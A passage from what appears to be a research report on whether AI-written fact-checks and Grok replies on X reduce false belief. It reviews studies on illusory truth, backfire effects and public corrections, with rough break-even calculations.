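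People may also stop contributing if AI does most of the writing. R Street found no sign of this up to March 2026, with people still writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. Later figures suggest a possible decline in the number of people's notes that are displayed. According to Miller and colleagues, the total number of displayed notes per day rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. If people wrote all the displayed notes at the start, say 100 a day, the total would now be 186. If the Community Writer still writes 52 percent of them, only 89 come from everyone else, including other AI writers, so displayed notes by people would have fallen by at least 11 percent.

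Readers still get many more notes than before, and contributors may see no reason to write one when a good AI note already exists. Miller and colleagues interpret the data this way because 42 percent of the posts with displayed notes in June had no human draft. But AI notes can't appear without raters, and contributors earn the right to write notes by rating other people's. If writing comes to seem pointless, some may lose interest in rating too.

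### How much faster notes would reduce spread

Speed matters because a note can't prevent reposts that have already happened, and AI writers can now start fairly early. Half of the posts on X's longest list were no more than 185 minutes old when they were added, and a tenth were no more than nine minutes old. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note that stayed up, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time. But the notes then have to wait for ratings. In R Street's data, the median time from draft to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

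Adding about three hours for the post to reach the list and six for the ratings gives a delay of about nine hours. This is only a rough estimate, because medians don't add up exactly and the figures come from different periods. If posts spread as they did in Renault and colleagues' data, and a note halves the reposts still to come, earlier display has these effects:

| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Reduction in total reposts |
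|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 20% | 10% |
| 9 hours | about 35% | about 17% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 25% |

To cut the time from nine hours to five, raters would have to reach a verdict in about two hours. In R Street's data, only 12.7 percent of the AI notes that received verdicts got them that quickly. Writing drafts faster can't save enough time, because an AI can already write a note in much less time than people take to rate it.

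R Street reports that the median wait for a verdict on a note fell from about 7.5 hours to about 5 over its study period, even as AI wrote more notes. Some of this improvement may not be real, because R Street downloaded the data in March 2026, before the slowest of the recent notes had received verdicts. This makes the latest waits look shorter than they were.

The Community Writer wrote 52 percent of displayed notes and received 55 percent of the views, about 13 percent more views per note than other writers got. Miller and colleagues credit speed for this too. But the Community Writer also looks for posts with enough visibility to attract ratings, so its choice of posts could explain the difference.

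The number of notes matters as well as their speed. In the previous section's rough estimate, one false post in ten had a displayed note, and notes reduced total reposts of false posts by about 1 percent. If there were 86 percent more notes and each reduced its post's reposts by 17 percent, the total reduction would rise to about 3 percent. This assumes that the extra notes go to false posts that are shared as widely as the others, and that AI notes discourage reposting as much as the notes in the earlier studies, which all used data from before X allowed AI to write notes.

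## When a correction is the first time someone hears the claim

The examples so far have used invented values for b, the false belief that one extra view of the original post adds, and c, the false belief that one view of the AI reply removes. But psychologists have been measuring something close to b for almost fifty years, and several teams have tested whether a correction can make people believe a false claim they had never heard before.

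### Why repeated claims seem truer

Hasher and colleagues first found the familiarity effect, which psychologists usually call the illusory truth effect, in a 1977 experiment. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes how participants judged the validity of true and false statements, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, they judged a mix of repeated and new statements, and rated the repeated ones as more valid whether or not they were true. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement takes less effort to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

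Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, they estimated the average effect at 0.37 standard deviations, which means the average repeated statement is rated as truer than about 64 percent of new ones. For headlines, which are more like posts on X than trivia statements are, the effect was only 0.17, which lowers that share to about 57 percent.

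Repetition seems to raise belief less when a claim is very implausible. An earlier study found that it raised belief in trivia about four times as much as belief in conspiracy theories, but the conspiracy theories were also less believable to begin with. Bowes and Fazio (2026, *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*) therefore matched each conspiracy theory with an equally plausible piece of false trivia. Among 296 Americans, repetition raised the average rating of the conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, and that of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, though a second analysis suggested that it was real but very small. The evidence on highly implausible statements is mixed. Some experiments have found that repetition has a small effect even on these, while Ye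 and colleagues cite others in which it didn't reliably raise belief.

In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 567 people immediately and then after a day, a week and a month. Repeated statements seemed truer than new ones at all four points, but the difference shrank over time.

Each further repetition of a claim adds less to people's belief in it. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, participants saw trivia statements up to 27 times and rated them a week later. Belief kept rising with repetition, but the largest increase came from the second exposure. An extra view of the flood photograph should therefore do more harm to someone who has barely heard the rumour about the dam than to someone who has already seen it six times.

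### Corrections shown to people who had never heard the claim

A correction usually has to repeat the claim, which makes the claim more familiar, and that familiarity may outlast the reader's memory of the correction.

In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested this with three experiments and 1,718 participants in total. They asked 91 other people to rate 48 claims, then picked six true and six false ones that hardly anyone knew. One true claim was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Some participants saw the claims as social media posts. Others saw only fact-checks, which repeated each claim and marked it TRUE or FALSE without explaining why. A third group saw the claims and then the fact-checks, and a control group saw neither.

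The researchers made it hard for the corrections to work. The corrections said only "FALSE", which is easier to forget than an explanation, and most participants answered the questions a week later, when memory of the fact-check had faded. The main measure was a set of inference questions, which asked about things that would follow from a claim without repeating it, because asking the control group directly whether they believed a claim would have exposed them to it.

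In the first experiment, with 371 people, the corrections backfired slightly. A week later, people who had seen only the fact-checks scored 5.40 out of 10 on the inference questions about false claims, compared with 5.06 for the control group. But when the researchers asked directly about belief, the two groups gave almost identical answers.

The second experiment repeated the first with 939 people, and the backfire disappeared. The inference scores were 4.99 for the fact-check group and 5.01 for the control group. Participants also rated their belief in the false claims from 0 to 10:

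| What participants saw | Belief when tested at once | Belief after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Neither claim nor fact-check | 4.29 | (tested once only) |
| Claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| Fact-check only | 2.37 | 3.99 |
| Claim, then fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |

The fact-checks worked very well at first, but most of the benefit faded within a week. Even so, people who first heard the claim from a correction believed it no more than people who had never heard it. Seeing the claim alone raised belief after a week, from 4.29 to 5.06.

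In the third experiment, 258 people memorised patterns of dots while reading the fact-checks. When the patterns were easy, the corrections still worked, with an inference score of 4.74 a week later against 5.11 for the control group. When the patterns were hard, the corrections no longer helped, but they didn't backfire either (5.08). Across all three experiments, the inference scores were about nine times more likely if corrections had no effect after a week on people new to the claim than if they had one.

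Ecker and colleagues weakened their comparison by recruiting the control group separately rather than assigning people to it at random. The control group had only one session, while about 16 percent of the people in the second experiment's delayed groups never came back for the test. If the people who returned were more careful readers, the dropout could have hidden a small backfire effect.

### The case of the car that was not blue

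Autry and Duarte (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Correcting the unknown*. Participants read a story several paragraphs long. In one example, some versions mentioned early on that a man saw a blue car, and others didn't. Later, the story said the car was not blue, said it was red, or didn't mention its colour. When people had never read that the car was blue, the denial made them rely more on the idea that it was.

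Autry and Duarte argue that their denials differed from those in earlier studies because readers had no reason to expect them. If someone has just said a car was blue, "the car was not blue" is an ordinary correction. If nobody has mentioned the colour, readers have to work out why the writer is bringing it up, and the extra thought may make them remember "blue". A claim stamped "FALSE" doesn't have this problem, because the reader sees the claim and its denial together.

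*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) offers a less alarming explanation. Some of the denials were about pointless details, such as a dining table that was "not square". People don't usually mention what shape a table isn't, so readers may reasonably have suspected there was a reason for the denial. The result also came from a single story. When Autry and Duarte used six stories in a second experiment, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

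Prike and colleagues then ran three experiments using denials that someone would have a reason to make. In one of their news reports, a football club drops its star player, and the chairman explains that this was not because of a failed drug test. Each participant read four reports, each in a different condition, which avoids the problem of a separately recruited control group. When 276 people were tested immediately, they were not significantly more likely to blame drugs after reading only the denial than after reading neither the rumour nor the denial. In an experiment with 604 people that used rating scales, the denial reduced belief in the claim at first but made no difference after a week.

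Denials from a source that readers distrusted were the exception. In the third experiment, a city spokesperson denied that a new stadium had caused the city's budget deficit. Some participants took the denial as a confession, and one wrote "so it is probably due to the sports arena". Distrusted denials increased reliance on the false claim in written answers but not on rating scales. The written measure may exaggerate the effect, because people who haven't heard a rumour almost never mention it, so their scores have almost no room to fall.

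A 2017 study found that correcting vaccine myths strengthened belief in them, but this result also failed to replicate in *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023), even after a week's delay. Current evidence suggests that a correction is unlikely to make readers believe a claim they hadn't heard before, unless they have a reason to distrust whoever is denying it.

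### The newsroom argument for silence

Journalists have long worried, since well before Grok, that reporting on falsehoods could spread them. For *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), the best-known statement of the problem, the media scholar Whitney Phillips interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media, mainly about coverage of trolls and white nationalists around the 2016 US election. Phillips argues that even critical coverage gave these groups visibility and legitimacy they could not have won alone, and that it encouraged others to copy their tactics.

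Claire Wardle co-founded First Draft, an organisation that trained journalists to deal with misinformation. In First Draft's *5 Lessons for Reporting in an Age of Disinformation*, she advises reporters to leave a rumour alone until it passes a tipping point. This happens when the rumour leaves a niche community, spreads quickly on one platform or jumps to another. Reporting earlier gives attention to something that might have died out, but if reporters wait much longer, the falsehood will already have taken hold.

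The tipping point has no fixed number. Kwan (2019), in *Responsible Reporting in an Age of Information Disorder*, suggests that a false accusation shared 5,000 times is more newsworthy than one shared five times, however outrageous it is. According to First Draft's *Responsible reporting on disinformation*, the organisation waited to discuss one hoax during a British election campaign until it had reached established media and the politician concerned had responded. It did not discuss many other rumours. More recently, a guide from the University of Wisconsin's Center for Journalism Ethics (2024) advised that most disinformation doesn't deserve professional coverage, because the risk of amplifying it outweighs the benefit.

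One objection to staying silent is that it leaves the claim unopposed among people who have already seen it. In Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, people who had seen only the claim rated it 5.06 a week later, compared with 3.82 for those who had also seen a fact-check. Phillips also takes this objection seriously. The reporters in the study worried as much about ignoring false stories as about publicising them, partly because another outlet might cover the story first and do it badly.

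The experiments weaken the argument for silence, but the tipping point makes sense even if nobody who reads a debunk ends up believing the rumour, because many people see only the headline. Kwan cites an estimate that nobody clicks on 59 percent of the links mentioned on Twitter. Suppose a newspaper's debunk appears in front of 100,000 people, and a tenth of them see only a headline repeating the claim, which affects them as the claim alone affected participants in the experiment. Suppose also that people new to the claim who read the whole article are unaffected.

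If only 500 of the 100,000 had already heard the rumour, about 9,950 newcomers see just the headline. At 0.77 points each, the article adds about 7,700 points of false belief, and it removes only about 560 by correcting the 450 people who had heard the rumour and read the article. If half of the 100,000 had already heard it, the article adds about 3,900 points and removes about 56,000. The article therefore increases false belief overall unless enough people have already heard the rumour.

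This calculation leaves out some of the harms that concern Phillips and Wardle. A debunk supplies keywords that curious readers can search for, and it can reward people who wanted attention. Wardle writes that when news outlets fact-checked a controversy about Emmanuel Macron's finances before the 2017 French election, users of the message board 4chan celebrated the debunks as a "form of engagement". An experiment that measures belief in a single claim can't detect either effect.

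### Who meets the claim because of an AI reply

A newspaper that debunks an obscure rumour introduces it to new readers. But an AI reply is usually read by people who have already seen the claim, because the person who tags Grok has seen the original post, and so have most of the people who scroll far enough down the thread to find the answer. The risk is to people who see the post only because the thread made it more visible.

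If someone new to the claim also reads the reply, the extra exposure probably does no harm. In the experiment, people who saw both the claim and the fact-check believed the claim slightly less a week later than people who saw neither. So did people who saw only the fact-check, as someone might in a screenshot of Grok's answer. Both differences were small enough that they may not be real, but neither suggested that the fact-check increased belief.

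Grok's answers are also very different from the statement that the car was not blue, because readers can see that Grok is denying the dam burst in reply to someone who asked about it. An answer that says the photograph shows an older flood should work better than a bare denial, because people find a correction more convincing when it gives an alternative explanation. The result about distrusted denials is more worrying, because a reader who distrusts Musk might treat Grok's denial of a rumour about him much as participants treated the city spokesperson's denial, though none of these experiments used AI replies.

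Many third parties will see only the claim, and for them b is positive. If we treat the ten-point belief ratings as rough probabilities, the second experiment gives b = 0.077 and, for people who have already seen the claim, c = 0.124. With R = 44, the break-even point is 44 × 0.124 / 0.077, or about 71 extra views. The first experiment gives b = 0.043 and c = 0.095, so its break-even point is about 97, although its estimate of b could be due to chance. When people in the second experiment were tested immediately, c was 0.196, close to the 0.2 in the original example, but b was not positive.

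The same figures give the share of extra viewers who must read a correction for the added exposure to cause no net harm. Each extra view adds b, and a share s of the viewers then lose c, so the total is zero when s = b / c, which is 62 percent in the second experiment and 45 percent in the first. A displayed note might reach that share, since it appears with the post. An AI reply with a few dozen views, under a post with tens of thousands, will fall far short of it if the extra viewers behave like the rest of the post's audience.

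However, b is probably much lower in a real feed. Ecker and colleagues chose claims that were neither very plausible nor very implausible, and showed each one on its own for at least three seconds, which is longer than many posts get in a feed. People scrolling through X may also be watching television. Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024), in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, gave participants a second task, such as counting the vowels in a word, while they read or judged claims. Repetition increased belief less when people had a second task.

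Bowes and Fazio's results for conspiracy theories give a lower estimate of b. Repetition raised the theories' ratings by 0.08 on a 1-to-6 scale, or 1.6 percent of its range, so b = 0.016. If c stays at 0.124, the break-even point rises to about 340 extra views. This estimate is crude because it combines two studies with different claims and delays, and people reading Grok's answer may also be distracted, which would lower c. But both break-even points, 71 and 340, fall between the 44 and 440 in the earlier examples, so even with measured values of b, a typical reply doesn't need much amplification to do net harm.

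Some of the asker's followers may see the original post and the request but not the answer. The question itself might protect them a little. Ye and colleagues found a familiarity effect of 0.10 when participants had judged whether statements were true on first seeing them, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. "Is this true?" invites the same judgement, though followers can ignore it, and the protection seems to wear off after about two days.

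For people who do read the answer, a clear verdict may work better than a cautious one. Ye and colleagues cite research in which the label "false" eliminated the familiarity effect, while a label saying that fact-checkers disputed the claim made little difference. Their own analysis included only a few studies of labels, and the average result was too uncertain to show whether labels help. If the research they cite holds for AI replies, calling the claim about the dam "disputed" could protect a newcomer from the familiarity effect little better than no answer would.

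## Whether corrections strengthen the false belief

Belief backfire occurs when a correction makes people who already believe a false claim more certain of it. Researchers have rarely found the effect, though they have looked for it many times since the experiment with 130 students that gave the idea much of its fame. Someone who already believes that the dam burst and that the government is hiding it might defend that belief, while people who have never heard the rumour have no reason to. If corrections made such believers more certain, the most widely read AI replies could do the most harm.

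### The experiment on weapons in Iraq

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) tested undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest in 2005 and 2006. In the first experiment, students read a mock Associated Press report of a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some students read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion. All the students then rated how much they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them right before American forces arrived.

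Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who saw no correction agreed with the claim, compared with 64 percent of those who saw one. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22 to 13 percent. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people silently argue against unwelcome information and may end up with more reasons for their original view than they started with. For example, someone who reads Grok's answer about the flood photograph might think of three new reasons for Grok to lie.

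But the experiment included only 33 conservatives. The percentages would fit 6 of 19 students who didn't read the correction and 9 of 14 who did, or 7 of 22 and 7 of 11. Either way, changing four answers would almost close the gap. The statement was also an awkward test of belief in the weapons, because a student who had just read that nobody found any could treat "Saddam hid them" as the explanation for why none were found.

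When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in spring 2006, with a simpler article and question, the result reversed. The correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons, except for those who considered Iraq the country's most important problem. They suggested that conservatives might have come to care less about the war, that the Bush administration had moved away from the weapons argument, or that the new wording had left less room for counter-arguments.

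Nyhan (2021) reports in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that two of the pair's five studies showed a backfire effect. He complains that the press presented this as a general rule. ABC News, for example, told its audience that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs.

### Looking for the effect on 52 issues

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, made the largest attempt to reproduce the result. In five experiments with more than 10,000 participants, they corrected false claims on 52 issues, chosen because people's ideology should make them resist correction. None of the 52 corrections backfired. In a summary for the Institute for Public Relations, also titled *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Flynn and Li point out that this was true even when both the claim and the politician making it matched the participant's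 side. They add that most people seem to avoid the mental effort of arguing with a correction.

The researchers told Poynter (2016) that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. But people across the political spectrum moved at least part of the way towards the facts. Political loyalty seems to affect how far a correction moves people much more than whether it moves them towards the facts or away from them.

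Most of this evidence was American, so Porter and Wood next worked with fact-checking organisations in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They tested 22 fact-checks in September and October 2020, randomly assigning people to see them or not. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) reports that the fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries, and that most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Wood told the Institution of Engineering and Technology's magazine that they found no evidence of backfire in any country (*Fact checking shown to be highly effective in four country study*).

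Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, tried to create favourable conditions for a backfire. They showed people in the United States, France and South Africa real posts about the 2024 Olympics, including claims about transgender athletes and security threats, and tested them again after the Games. The 680 participants believed false claims they had earlier seen in fact-checks about as much as new false claims, and the difference of 0.048 standard deviations could easily be due to chance.

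The fact-checks had one unwanted effect, which was to make people slightly more likely to think that others believed the false claims (by 0.125 standard deviations). This makes sense, since a fact-check suggests that some people believe the claim. Readers of a thread with fifty requests to Grok might likewise overestimate how many people believe the dam burst, even if they don't believe it themselves.

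Nyhan and Reifler also changed their minds. They worked with Wood and Porter on a study in which correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime reduced misperceptions among supporters of both presidential candidates. In the 2021 article, Nyhan concludes that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice" and don't explain why false beliefs persist.

### How a noisy question can look like a backfire

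Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) argue in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* that unreliable measurement could partly explain why several studies after 2010 reported the effect if it is so rare. In their review, 81 percent of the reported backfires came from studies that measured belief with a single question. Backfires appeared in 37 percent of the results based on one question, but in only 8 percent of those based on several.

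This can happen in a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people whose real belief that the dam burst is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The question is so vague that each answer is randomly 3 points too high or too low, so about half the people answer 2 and half answer 8. A correction then lowers everyone's real belief to 4, and they answer the same question with 1 or 7, again at random.

| First answer | Average second answer | Apparent change | Real change |
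|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | +2 | −1 |
| 8 | 4 | −4 | −1 |
| Everyone (average 5) | 4 | −1 | −1 |

The correction lowered everyone's belief by 1 point, but a researcher who looked only at the apparent sceptics, the people who first answered 2, would conclude that it had raised their belief by 2 points. Their first answers were low by chance, and not all of their second answers were. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

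A comparison group that answers twice without seeing the correction would reveal the mistake. Belief among its apparent sceptics would rise from 2 to 5, 1 point above the 4 reached by the sceptics who saw the correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that nearly all the studies that measured belief before and after a correction lacked such a group. Asking several questions also helps because the random errors partly cancel out. This is one reason Ecker and colleagues used several when they tried and failed to replicate the vaccine backfire.

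Nyhan and Reifler's experiment asked about belief only once, so this problem can't explain its backfire result, but chance can produce a backfire when researchers compare small groups. If the correction had no effect, a gap as large as the one among the 33 conservatives would appear in that direction about 3 or 4 percent of the time. A researcher who checked ten separate groups of that size would have roughly a 30 percent chance of finding at least one such gap. Nyhan and Reifler's statistical model, which used all 130 students and their full range of answers, gave stronger evidence than this comparison, but the 2006 result is a good reason not to rely on that evidence.

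Studies with a single question may also have covered more divisive topics, so the gap between 37 and 8 percent doesn't prove that bad questions cause backfires. Swire-Thompson and colleagues don't rule out a real backfire among particular people or on particular issues. It would have to be uncommon, though, or the large experiments would have found more of it.

### Corrections fade, and attitudes often stay the same

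Two weaker findings have much better support than backfire, and people sometimes confuse them with it. One is that the effect of a correction fades. Suppose a reader's belief that the dam burst falls from 60 percent to 40 percent after Grok's answer, then rises to 50 percent over the next month. The correction has lost half its effect, but the reader still believes the claim less than before, and it would be a backfire only if belief rose above 60 percent.

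Nyhan's example is the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. After Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more people accepted that he was born in the country, but by 2012 acceptance had fallen back to its earlier level. The evidence was better than most corrections can offer, but people kept hearing the claim from politicians and media they trusted. Corrections often fade because people hear the correction once and the claim many times.

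The four-country experiments show that a correction's effect doesn't always fade completely within two weeks. With the unexplained "FALSE" verdicts in the previous section, about a third of the reduction in belief disappeared within a week. A value of c measured minutes after the correction is therefore too high for estimating belief on election day. Familiarity also weakens with time, so b falls too, and it isn't obvious whether b or c falls faster.

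Researchers have also found that people may accept a fact without changing their attitude. They might agree that the photograph is old but still think that the government neglects its dams. Nyhan describes studies in which people on both sides updated their factual beliefs but interpreted the new facts in line with their politics, for instance by changing whom they blamed. In some experiments, however, attitudes did shift.

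People often accept a false claim because it suits opinions they already hold. If correcting the claim doesn't change those opinions, an AI reply can do only limited good, but one more exposure to the claim may not change them much either. The test with V, b, R and c measures only belief in the claim, not votes or feelings towards a politician.

Nyhan also thinks corrections mostly fail because they don't reach the right people. Before the 2016 US election, only 3 percent of the Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. An AI reply appears in the same thread as the claim, but few people see it, and it may reach an even smaller share of the claim's audience.

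### What happens when AI writes the fact-check

The most direct evidence on AI replies comes from Renault and colleagues, who ran a preregistered survey experiment (one whose plan is recorded in advance) with 1,592 people in the United States. Fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Those studies used different claims and participants, so the similar results suggest that AI fact-checks aren't much weaker than professional ones, but don't show that the two are equally persuasive.

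When the researchers revealed which AI had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. On X, the reply always comes from an account called Grok, so the version of the experiment that named the AI is more realistic. Republicans use Grok more than Democrats do and are probably also more willing to believe it.

The partisan split in trust may be less damaging than it sounds. Posts by Republicans attract more fact-check requests, and the people who believe a false Republican post are probably mostly Republicans. A correction from a source they trust could remove more false belief than one from a source that only Democrats trust. This advantage would disappear for a false claim popular among Democrats.

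A correction can also affect one party more than the other without backfiring. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reviews research in which labels from human fact-checkers reduced Democrats' willingness to share false news more than Republicans', though both groups generally became less willing. Grok's corrections could likewise have a large effect on one party and a small effect in the same direction on the other.

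An older experiment came closer to finding that AI fact-checks backfire. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a study, published in 2024, in which DeVerna and colleagues recruited 2,159 Americans and showed some of them political headlines with fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5. The AI correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. When it was unsure about a false headline, people believed that headline more.

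Readers may have taken "unsure" as a sign that the story could be true. An AI reply can increase false belief this way when it gives no verdict, which is different from people rejecting a clear one. ChatGPT 3.5 is also far weaker than current models, so the result is more useful as a warning about vague answers than as an estimate of how Grok performs now.

### Whether an AI label weakens a fact-check

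Many people say they trust automated fact-checks less. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* cites a national survey in which American adults rated labels from algorithms as less effective than those from professional fact-checkers. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports an experiment on health misinformation in which the label "AI-written" made debunking texts seem less persuasive, whether a person or an AI had written them.

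But people's stated opinions of a text may differ from its effect on their beliefs. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people. They presented fact-checks as human work or as AI-assisted, with the AI's supposed role ranging from retrieving a human fact-check to writing the whole text. Reading the fact-checks still made people better at telling true claims from false ones when they were told that AI was involved.

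Research on political messages has found something similar. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes an experiment in which messages about policy were equally persuasive with a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human expert, or no label. Most participants had noticed the label, since 92 percent said they believed it. However, readers can judge an argument for a policy without trusting its author. To accept a correction that a photograph is three years old, most readers have to trust whoever checked it, unless the reply links to the original.

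Some people may even prefer fact-checks from AI. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) recruited 1,450 Republicans for a simulated social network with invented posts endorsing real statements by Trump, most of which were false. AI labels reduced engagement with the false posts more reliably than labels from independent fact-checkers. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased. In a 2020 study, by contrast, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, so attitudes may have changed as people got used to chatbots.

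In Hegemann's study, fact-checking labels of all kinds reduced engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5 percent. The study measured reactions, reposts and comments, not belief. Someone can stop liking a post because an AI has labeled it false and still think it is true.

*When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the mixed results. Among 291 American adults, trust in a fact-check depended on whether it triggered the "positive machine heuristic", a favourable assumption about how machines work. An AI label could therefore raise one reader's trust and lower another's, leaving the average unchanged. On current evidence, the words "written by AI" probably do little harm to a short fact-check on average. Grok's connection to Musk may matter more than the fact that it is an AI.

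### Why long conversations are a poor guide

The strongest results on AI and false beliefs come from private conversations. One of the best-known papers, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, reports that these conversations durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories (discussed in Hendrix 2024, *Using AI to Engage People about Conspiracy Beliefs*). People sometimes cite this work as evidence that Grok's replies must be persuasive too.

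In a later experiment, described in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people debated a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that some of them believed was a human, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Among those who believed this, confidence in the theory fell by 13.76 percentage points more than in a control group. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, the effect was 5.88 points smaller, or about 7.9 points. Here the AI label did make a large difference, perhaps because being polite to a person, or wanting their approval, matters more in a conversation than in a short text.

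A chatbot in these studies can find out why someone believes the claim and respond to that reason. If the person says the news is censored, the chatbot can address censorship in its next message. Grok's public answers are short, and most people who see one didn't ask the question. Someone who thinks the government is hiding the dam burst may see an answer to another person's question about the photograph's age.

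*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) is closer to the situation on X, and found that a bot's responses, personalised for each participant, moved people towards accurate beliefs. But a public reply can be personalised for at most one person, the user who asked for the fact-check, and that user probably doubted the post already.

### How much belief one view removes

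No one has measured c for AI replies in real threads. A short comment from an ordinary user beneath a false post is a better stand-in than a chatbot conversation. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) tested such comments in March 2021 with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Participants saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw short comments debunking four of the false posts, and another saw comments that also linked to a news organisation's fact-check.

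Participants rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 3. Dividing the change by 3 gives a rough value for c:

| Country | c for a comment without a link | c for a comment with a link |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Brazil | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| India | 0.027 | 0.053 |

The average is 0.028, far below the 0.2 in this report's first example. Only the result for India with a link was statistically significant. The British figures are low partly because few participants there believed the claims beforehand, so a correction had little belief to reduce.

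An AI reply should do somewhat better than these comments because it usually explains more. Renault and colleagues' results also suggest that people who read one respond about as well as they would to a professional fact-check. The previous section's value of 0.124, for people who read a fact-check and answered questions a week later, is therefore reasonable for an attentive reader who had already seen the claim. But not every view involves reading the reply. If 40 percent do, and the others have no effect, c is about 0.05.

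That is the best current estimate, and it is partly a guess, because the 40 percent is an assumption. Anything from 0.01 to 0.12 seems plausible. With 44 views, the AI reply would remove between about 0.4 and 5.3 believers, and these are the numbers of extra views of the original post that would cancel its benefit:

| c | Break-even if b = 0.016 | Break-even if b = 0.077 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 28 | 6 |
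| 0.05 | 138 | 29 |
| 0.12 | 330 | 69 |

The table makes AI replies look worse than they are if people who scroll past the original post pay it just as little attention. Both values of b come from experiments in which participants had to look at the claim. If only 40 percent of the extra viewers take in the claim, b falls by the same proportion as c, and the break-even points for the middle row return to about 340 and 71, the figures for attentive readers.

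The break-even point depends on the ratio of c to b. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing a fake headline once raised belief by about as much as a tag calling it "disputed by third-party fact-checkers" lowered it. For a correction that weak, the ratio is about 1, and 44 extra views cancel 44 views of the reply. A clear answer with evidence should have a higher ratio, if it is right. Wack and Warren cite figures showing that Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9 percent of 188 posts, and that the fact-checkers agreed with one another only slightly more often.

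## How people react to being corrected in public

Someone can accept that a photograph they posted is three years old and still resent being corrected by Grok in front of their followers. Studies of belief mostly test people who read a correction of someone else's post. The person who wrote the post has a reputation to protect and can respond in more ways, such as deleting the post, arguing, or later sharing something worse. The test with V, b, R and c can account for a deletion, because a deleted post gets no more views, but it leaves out whatever the person posts next.

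### The Twitter experiment

The best-known evidence that public corrections make people behave worse comes from a field experiment by Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*. They identified 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked, such as a story that Ukraine had given the Clinton Foundation more money than any other country. Automated accounts posing as ordinary people then replied to these users in public. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the replies politely said that the article might not be true and linked to the Snopes page.

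*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about what appear to be the same corrections. The researchers presented six of the accounts as Democrats and six as Republicans, and bought each one 1,000 followers to make it look real. About three quarters of the users they corrected were conservative, and none had more than 10,000 followers.

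The researchers planned to correct everyone on randomly chosen days, so that people still waiting could serve as the comparison group. If one user got a reply on 1 February and another wasn't due one until 8 February, the researchers could compare what the two shared in the 24 hours after the first reply. Over many such comparisons, chance differences between users should largely cancel out. This is a stepped-wedge design, according to 1cademy's *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), a set of student notes on the paper. According to the same notes, the accounts sent 1,586 corrections between 30 January and 12 February 2020 before Twitter suspended them, and about 130 never arrived.

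In the 24 hours after being corrected, people retweeted news sources of roughly 1 percent lower quality. Their retweets also became over 1 percent more partisan and about 3 percent more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves didn't get worse.

These changes are too small to notice in a single account. They could matter if they lasted, since people ask Grok to check thousands of posts a day, but the researchers measured only the first day.

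### Why only the retweets got worse

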